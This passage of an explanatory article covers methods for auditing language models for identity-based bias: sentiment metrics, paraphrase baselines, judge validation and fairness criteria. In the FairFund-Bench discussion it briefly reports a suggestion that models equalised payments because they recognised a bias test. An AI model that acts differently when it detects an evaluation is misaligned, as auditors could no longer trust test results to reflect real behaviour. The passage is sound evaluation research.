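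Tone scores can also differ because of the group itself, especially if its name implies a difficulty. Barriers are a relevant topic when a model is told that a user has a mobility impairment, but not when it is told only that the user is a man. This could also apply to labels such as "working poor" in the news audit. It doesn't explain every case, since in the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4's texts about atheism had lower sentiment than its texts about Judaism, and neither is a hardship.

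Models can be similar on one measure and differ on another. ChatGPT and Alpaca had almost the same gap in agency, but ChatGPT's gap in positivity was about three times as large. In the disability audit, the models differed much more in the judge's ratings than in their VADER results. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model whose tone varies little across groups also has content that varies little, or that a result for one model will hold for another.

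Sentiment scores should also detect differences more easily in text about a person than in text addressed to them. A reference letter evaluates someone, so a model that rates a candidate lower will probably praise them less, which can lower the sentiment score. This fits Sheng and colleagues' finding that sentiment and regard nearly coincide when a text describes what a person is like. In advice, much of the positive wording is courtesy to the reader, and the model's assumptions about them appear in what it recommends.

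The audits are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because none of them had the same models write both kinds of text for the same identities. They also differed greatly in sample size. ChatGPT's letters for men and women differed in positivity by 0.15 standard deviations, and it took thousands of letters to establish that gap. With 30 answers per identity, the career audit had a standard error of about 0.18 on its effect sizes, so it could easily have missed a gap in tone that large.

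## Choosing metrics for an audit

An auditor should decide what would count as harm before choosing a metric, because every metric misses some kinds of difference. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Choose a measure that would change if the harm occurred.
3. Set a baseline by measuring how far answers differ for reasons unrelated to identity.
4. Put the scores on a common scale.
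5. Test the direction of the difference as well as its size.
6. Have people read the answers that the measure flags.

### Matching the measure to the harm

In the jobs example, the model tells A to ask a manager for a raise and B to ask a landlord for more time. The possible harm is that the model assumes B is short of money because of B's group. A suitable measure is the share of replies that assume financial hardship. A person or a judge (a language model that scores replies) can record this by answering one yes-or-no question about each reply.

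Before collecting data, the auditor can try the measure on a few invented pairs that contain the harm. VADER fails this test on the jobs answers because it gives both 0.44. A TF-IDF distance detects the change of advice, but it would also rise if the model only reworded A's answer. The hardship question should detect the change of advice and ignore the rewording.

The table suggests measures for four common harms.

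| Harm | Example | Measure | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning tone | "Even someone like you can manage a budget" | Regard, or sentiment towards the user | The tool reacts to the name of the group |
| Unequal advice | A raise for A, more time for B | Comparison of claims, or a fixed question about the advice | The user gave a good reason for different advice |
| Stereotyped roles | "Your colleagues can guide you" instead of "You can guide your colleagues" | Agency, or a question about what the answer assumes | The users described different jobs |
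| Unequal confidence | "You might perhaps ask for a raise" instead of "Ask for a raise" | Hedging words per 100 words | A listed word has another meaning, as "can" does |

An auditor worried about several harms needs several measures, but each one raises the chance of a false alarm. It helps to name the main test before collecting the data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their audit of hiring, lending and medical triage.

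### Setting a baseline

Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing a medical exam question changed a model's answer almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did. They point out that a gender swap always changes the words of the prompt too, so the auditor can't tell whether the gender or the new wording changed the answer.

They recommend comparing each identity change with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text. When they asked a model whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed its answer in about 6% of cases, and paraphrasing 60% changed it in about 14%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore make a one-word identity change look harmless, and a light one would make a long identity statement look worse than it is.

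Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-analyse an earlier study that had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. They made four kinds of change to 100 patient descriptions, asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each, and scored the answers with five metrics. Only five of the 120 tests remained significant after correction. All five involved exaggerated, colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

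Repeated runs of the same prompt would have been a weaker check than paraphrases. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the answers changed more than they did between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 differences were no longer significant when measured against paraphrases. The news audit used repeated runs to set its noise floor, so its neutral labels, such as "Group A", are the better control for a change of wording.

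A non-significant result doesn't prove that gender has no effect. The medical samples were small, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to find. But the method can detect bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its odds against "nurse") by about 0.5. Across 4,472 biographies, the effect on the larger model was far too consistent to be chance, but it changed the model's decision only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model was already nearly certain about most people.

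Audits can produce alarming figures when they have no baseline for how much answers to the same prompt vary. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* used a similarity cut-off of 0.9 and found "fairness bugs" in 75% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 88% for Mistral 7B and 93% for Llama 2. The paper calls this cut-off the most effective setting, but raising a cut-off always flags at least as many pairs, whether or not they show bias. Two answers to an unchanged prompt might fall below 0.9 nearly as often.

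For the jobs question, the auditor should run each prompt many times and run versions with the opening sentence reworded. The most sensitive metrics that Yang and colleagues tested require the model's probabilities for a fixed set of options, so they don't work for paragraphs of advice. For open-ended answers, the auditor can compare how similar answers are between groups with how similar they are within each group, as FiSCo does, or compare the share of each group's answers that have a particular feature.

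### A common scale and a direction

Suppose the auditor collects 50 answers for A and 50 for B. The model assumes hardship in 20% of A's answers and 50% of B's, and rewording A's opening sentence raises A's share only to 24%. The average sentiment score is 0.02 lower for B. To compare these invented differences, the auditor can divide each by the standard deviation of individual answers:

hardship: (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.48 ≈ 0.63

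sentiment: 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20

Here 0.48 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure when 35% of all answers are "yes", and 0.10 is an assumed value for sentiment. With 50 answers per person, the standard error of either result is about 0.20. The difference in hardship is about three standard errors from zero, while the difference in sentiment is only one. The auditor has good evidence that the advice differs but can't conclude much about the tone.

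A difference that is hard to detect can still matter. One contemptuous sentence in 50 answers would barely change the average sentiment, but the company should fix it.

Direction matters because the distance between two answers is the same whichever person gets the worse one. Suppose the auditor asks 40 questions about the economy, and the model assumes hardship only for A in 20 of them and only for B in the other 20. The average distance would be large, but B's share of hardship answers minus A's would be zero, because neither person would be worse off overall.

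Yang and colleagues test direction with a regression:

Δ = βd + ε

Δ is the change in the model's output after a swap, and d is 1 for a swap to female and -1 for a swap to male. β is the average shift in the direction of the swap, and ε is the rest of the change. A large distance with a β near zero would mean that identity affects the answers without consistently favouring either group. That may still be a fault, but it isn't evidence of discrimination against either one.

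### Rating, ranking and open-ended answers

The form of the question can also affect the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names to signal race and gender. When models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher ratings than White ones (by 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 points). When they ranked several appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions lower, though the Hispanic result was not quite significant. There was no effect for Black claimants in the rankings. The direction therefore clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and the differences were tiny in both formats.

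The models also divided $10,000 among claimants. When the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model always split the money equally. When the appeals also described different situations, which disguised the test, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise could be noise, because Lukk averages absolute gaps, which chance can only increase. Either way, the claimant's story mattered more than race, as appeals that blamed outside causes received $469 more than those that blamed the claimant's own choices.

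Vohra and Ravikiran used 40,726 requests to test whether the reversal extends to hiring, lending and triage, and they didn't find it. In hiring, Black applicants' rating advantage was about half what Lukk reported and not significant after correction. Their ranking data for hiring rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but the data for lending and triage do not. When they reran Lukk's own appeals on five newer models, the effects went in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The reversal may depend on the subject of the appeals, or on whether the model must rank them without ties, which Vohra and Ravikiran allowed.

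Lukk suggests that the payments might be equal because the models recognised a bias test. When asked openly what the request was for, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested described 89% of bundles of identical applications as fairness or bias tests. But they also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby, so they may simply treat identical applications identically. They never described a request about a single application as a bias test, which is reassuring about audits that send counterfactual prompts one at a time.

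An auditor can easily create a false appearance of bias. In one side test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the researchers then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points. An auditor who gives each group only a sample of the questions should check that the samples match.

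People individually ask a chatbot about the jobs report and expect a written answer, so a test that makes the model rank A and B, or choose between them, would be a poor measure of the advice they get.

### Tools that score more than tone

*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source software package that creates test prompts for a particular use, collects the answers and scores them, so auditors don't need to write all of these measures themselves. The package includes measures of toxicity and stereotypes, comparisons of counterfactual answers, and a framework for choosing among them. A sample output in *Bring Your Own Prompts* lists a cosine similarity of 0.83, two measures of shared word sequences at 0.52 and 0.33, and a sentiment bias of 0.001. The values are only illustrative, but an auditor could easily misread such a list, because identical answers would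 score 1 on the first three measures and 0 on sentiment bias.

Eloundou and colleagues organised the results of their ChatGPT study by harm. They focused on answers that were worse, for instance less accurate, for users with certain names, and on differences that perpetuated harmful stereotypes. They also studied other differences but treated them as less serious. With this approach, the landlord advice would matter because of the assumption behind it, while a change from "manager" to "supervisor" would hardly matter.

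OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* identifies five ways an answer can be politically biased, including dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, and "asymmetric coverage", or selective emphasis. Asymmetric coverage is close to framing in Entman's sense, and a sentiment score could miss it completely. The test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with various political slants. OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and the remaining bias appeared mostly with emotionally charged prompts.

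Anthropic's test for political bias uses pairs of requests from opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and the other for an argument that it weakens it. The scores cover whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. The two essays are supposed to disagree, so measuring how far apart their content is would be useless. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness ratings of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4, all now older models. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

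Both companies vary the politics of the request rather than the identity of the user. An auditor could still apply some of their criteria, such as asymmetric coverage or equal detail, to counterfactual prompts.

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, score how models communicate when they answer questions about different countries. Their judges check four features:

- whether the answer takes the position of a cultural insider;
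- whether it uses human-like cues, such as empathy or a personal history;
- whether it makes generalisations about a group of people;
- whether it is reliable in style, informative, relevant and clear.

One study of how models communicate left out surface style, including sentiment, on the assumption that it could largely be recovered from the other features. For example, an empathetic answer tends to be positive. Leaving it out was reasonable for that purpose, but would be risky in an audit for demeaning tone, because an answer can be clear, relevant and free of generalisations and still be rude.

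These data can't show how a model treats different users, because the 376,000 questions come from Reddit forums about seven countries, and people ask different things about Korea than about Russia. To find out whether a model generalises more when it responds to one group than to another, an auditor would have to apply the same judges to counterfactual prompts.

### Checking the judge

Several of these tools use a language model as a judge, whose labels need to be tested. Pawar and colleagues had two people check 150 answers for each feature. Both people agreed with only 71% of the labels that marked an answer as generalising. One agreed with the judge 73% of the time on whether an answer was relevant, and the other only 51%. If the judge makes more errors on one group's answers, those errors can look like bias in the model being audited.

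A judge might mistake friendly wording for good advice, so an audit could record a difference in tone as a difference in quality. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes tone among 11 features that may sway a judge, and cites earlier work on judges that reward style. Its own results are mixed. The researchers altered 50 good answers in 11 ways, and six judges mostly scored the altered versions lower than the originals. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10 for wordy answers, and to 4.00 for answers with factual errors.

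These judges didn't simply reward emotional or elaborate writing. But penalizing it would be just as much of a problem for an audit, because the judge would still be scoring the same advice differently. Oddly, the researchers say they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9, yet GPT-4o later gave the answers with factual errors an average of 4.00. The judge's scores may depend heavily on its instructions.

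An auditor can test a judge by rewriting some answers in a warmer or cooler tone, without changing the advice, and checking whether the scores change. A second judge from another company is also useful. When Anthropic compared Claude and GPT-5 as graders, their grades differed on some pairs of answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude's grades seemed to depend more on whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

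### When different content is unfair

Even with a perfect measure, an auditor must still decide whether a difference is wrong. Some researchers count any difference beyond a set tolerance as a failure, as Xu and colleagues do in their definition of counterfactual invariance. This rule is simple, and it prevents a company from excusing stereotypes as personalisation. But Huang and colleagues point out that a model that wrote the same text whatever the prompt said about a person would count as fair, although it would be a worse model.

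Identical answers can also serve groups unequally. "Ask your manager for a raise" is useful to an employee and useless to someone who is self-employed or out of work. If most people in one group have a manager and many people in another don't, the same answer will help the first group more.

The case against tailoring is that a group label is often a poor guide to an individual. Even if people in B's group earn less on average, B may be well paid, and the model would be guessing B's income when it could easily ask. Eloundou and colleagues also warn that small differences could add up across ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users and reinforce stereotypes, even if no single user could detect the differences.

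Much of this dispute is about what a model can infer from an identity cue. "I am a veteran" makes information about veterans' benefits relevant, but it doesn't indicate whether the person can pay the rent. Readers of flagged answers can ask whether the difference follows from something the user said, whether the answer presents a guess as a fact, and whether the other user would have wanted the same information. The jobs answers do badly on the last question, because both users might have wanted to know that employers were hiring, that a raise was possible and that a landlord might agree to wait. A model could give both users all of this information and say that the part about rent applies only if they are having trouble paying.

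Where the text allows, the readers should not know which group each answer was for. They should also see some pairs that the measure did not flag, to check whether it missed anything, and some pairs from repeated runs of one prompt. If they judge the repeated answers unfair just as often, their verdicts are not evidence of bias.

### Whether tone still matters to readers

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for measuring tone in an audit, even though much else can change while sentiment stays level. The study used language models to rewrite an article about disaster relief in neutral or highly emotional language, with several viewpoints or only one. Each of 180 people read one of the four rewritten versions, and another 45 read the original. The table gives the average ratings before readers learned that a model had rewritten the article.

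| Version | Disgust (1 to 5) | Perceived bias (1 to 7) | Trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.62 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| Neutral, balanced | 3.07 | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 2.80 | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| Emotional, balanced | 3.36 | 5.36 | 5.44 |
| Emotional, one-sided | 3.36 | 5.16 | 5.42 |

Both emotional versions produced significantly more disgust than the original. They also seemed more biased than the neutral versions, by an average of 0.35 points, while the one-sided and balanced versions differed by only 0.01. The evidence on perceived bias is weak, though, because the overall test was only just significant (p = 0.046) and no pairwise difference remained significant after correction.

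The paper's introduction states that framing influenced perceived bias more than sentiment did, but its discussion states the opposite. The figures fit the discussion better. The researchers also had to discard 115 of the 225 sets of written comments, some of which were clearly AI-generated, and this casts doubt on how carefully people read the article. The study used one article and 45 readers per version, so it can't show how large these effects would be elsewhere. Its emotional versions also differed from the neutral ones far more than two polite chatbot answers would usually differ from each other.

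Framing may be harmful even though its effect is small. Someone who reads a one-sided article can't easily tell which viewpoints are missing, so they may not rate it as biased. Similarly, B can't know that A's answer mentioned a raise. A better test of framing would ask readers what they now believe about the cause of a problem, or what they plan to do about it.

### What happens when developers equalise only sentiment

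A developer who sees a sentiment disparity may train the model to reduce it. Huang and colleagues tried two ways. One made the model's internal state more similar for prompts with different identities, and the other did so only for the part related to sentiment. Both worked, and human ratings confirmed that the second reduced real differences in tone. The distance between sentiment scores for texts about designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056.

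Targeting sentiment alone preserved more of the relevant content than making the whole internal state similar, but it still lost some. Even at the mildest setting, the model trained on news mentioned the occupation in the prompt about a third less often than before. These were small models from 2019, so the size of the loss may differ in current models.

Training could also shrink the gap in sentiment scores without making the tone more equal. Suppose VADER's word ratings add up to 4 for A's answer and 2 for B's, which gives scores of 0.72 and 0.46. If the model makes both answers more gushing, adding enough friendly words to raise each sum by 8, the scores become 0.95 and 0.93. The gap falls from 0.26 to 0.02, although the sums still differ by 2.

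The jobs answers already have equal sentiment scores, so training that penalises only a difference in sentiment would not push the model to change either of them. B would still get the advice about the landlord, and the developer could report a sentiment disparity of zero. To find out whether training has helped, the developer needs to test the model on measures not used in training, including whether it still uses relevant facts that people give about themselves.
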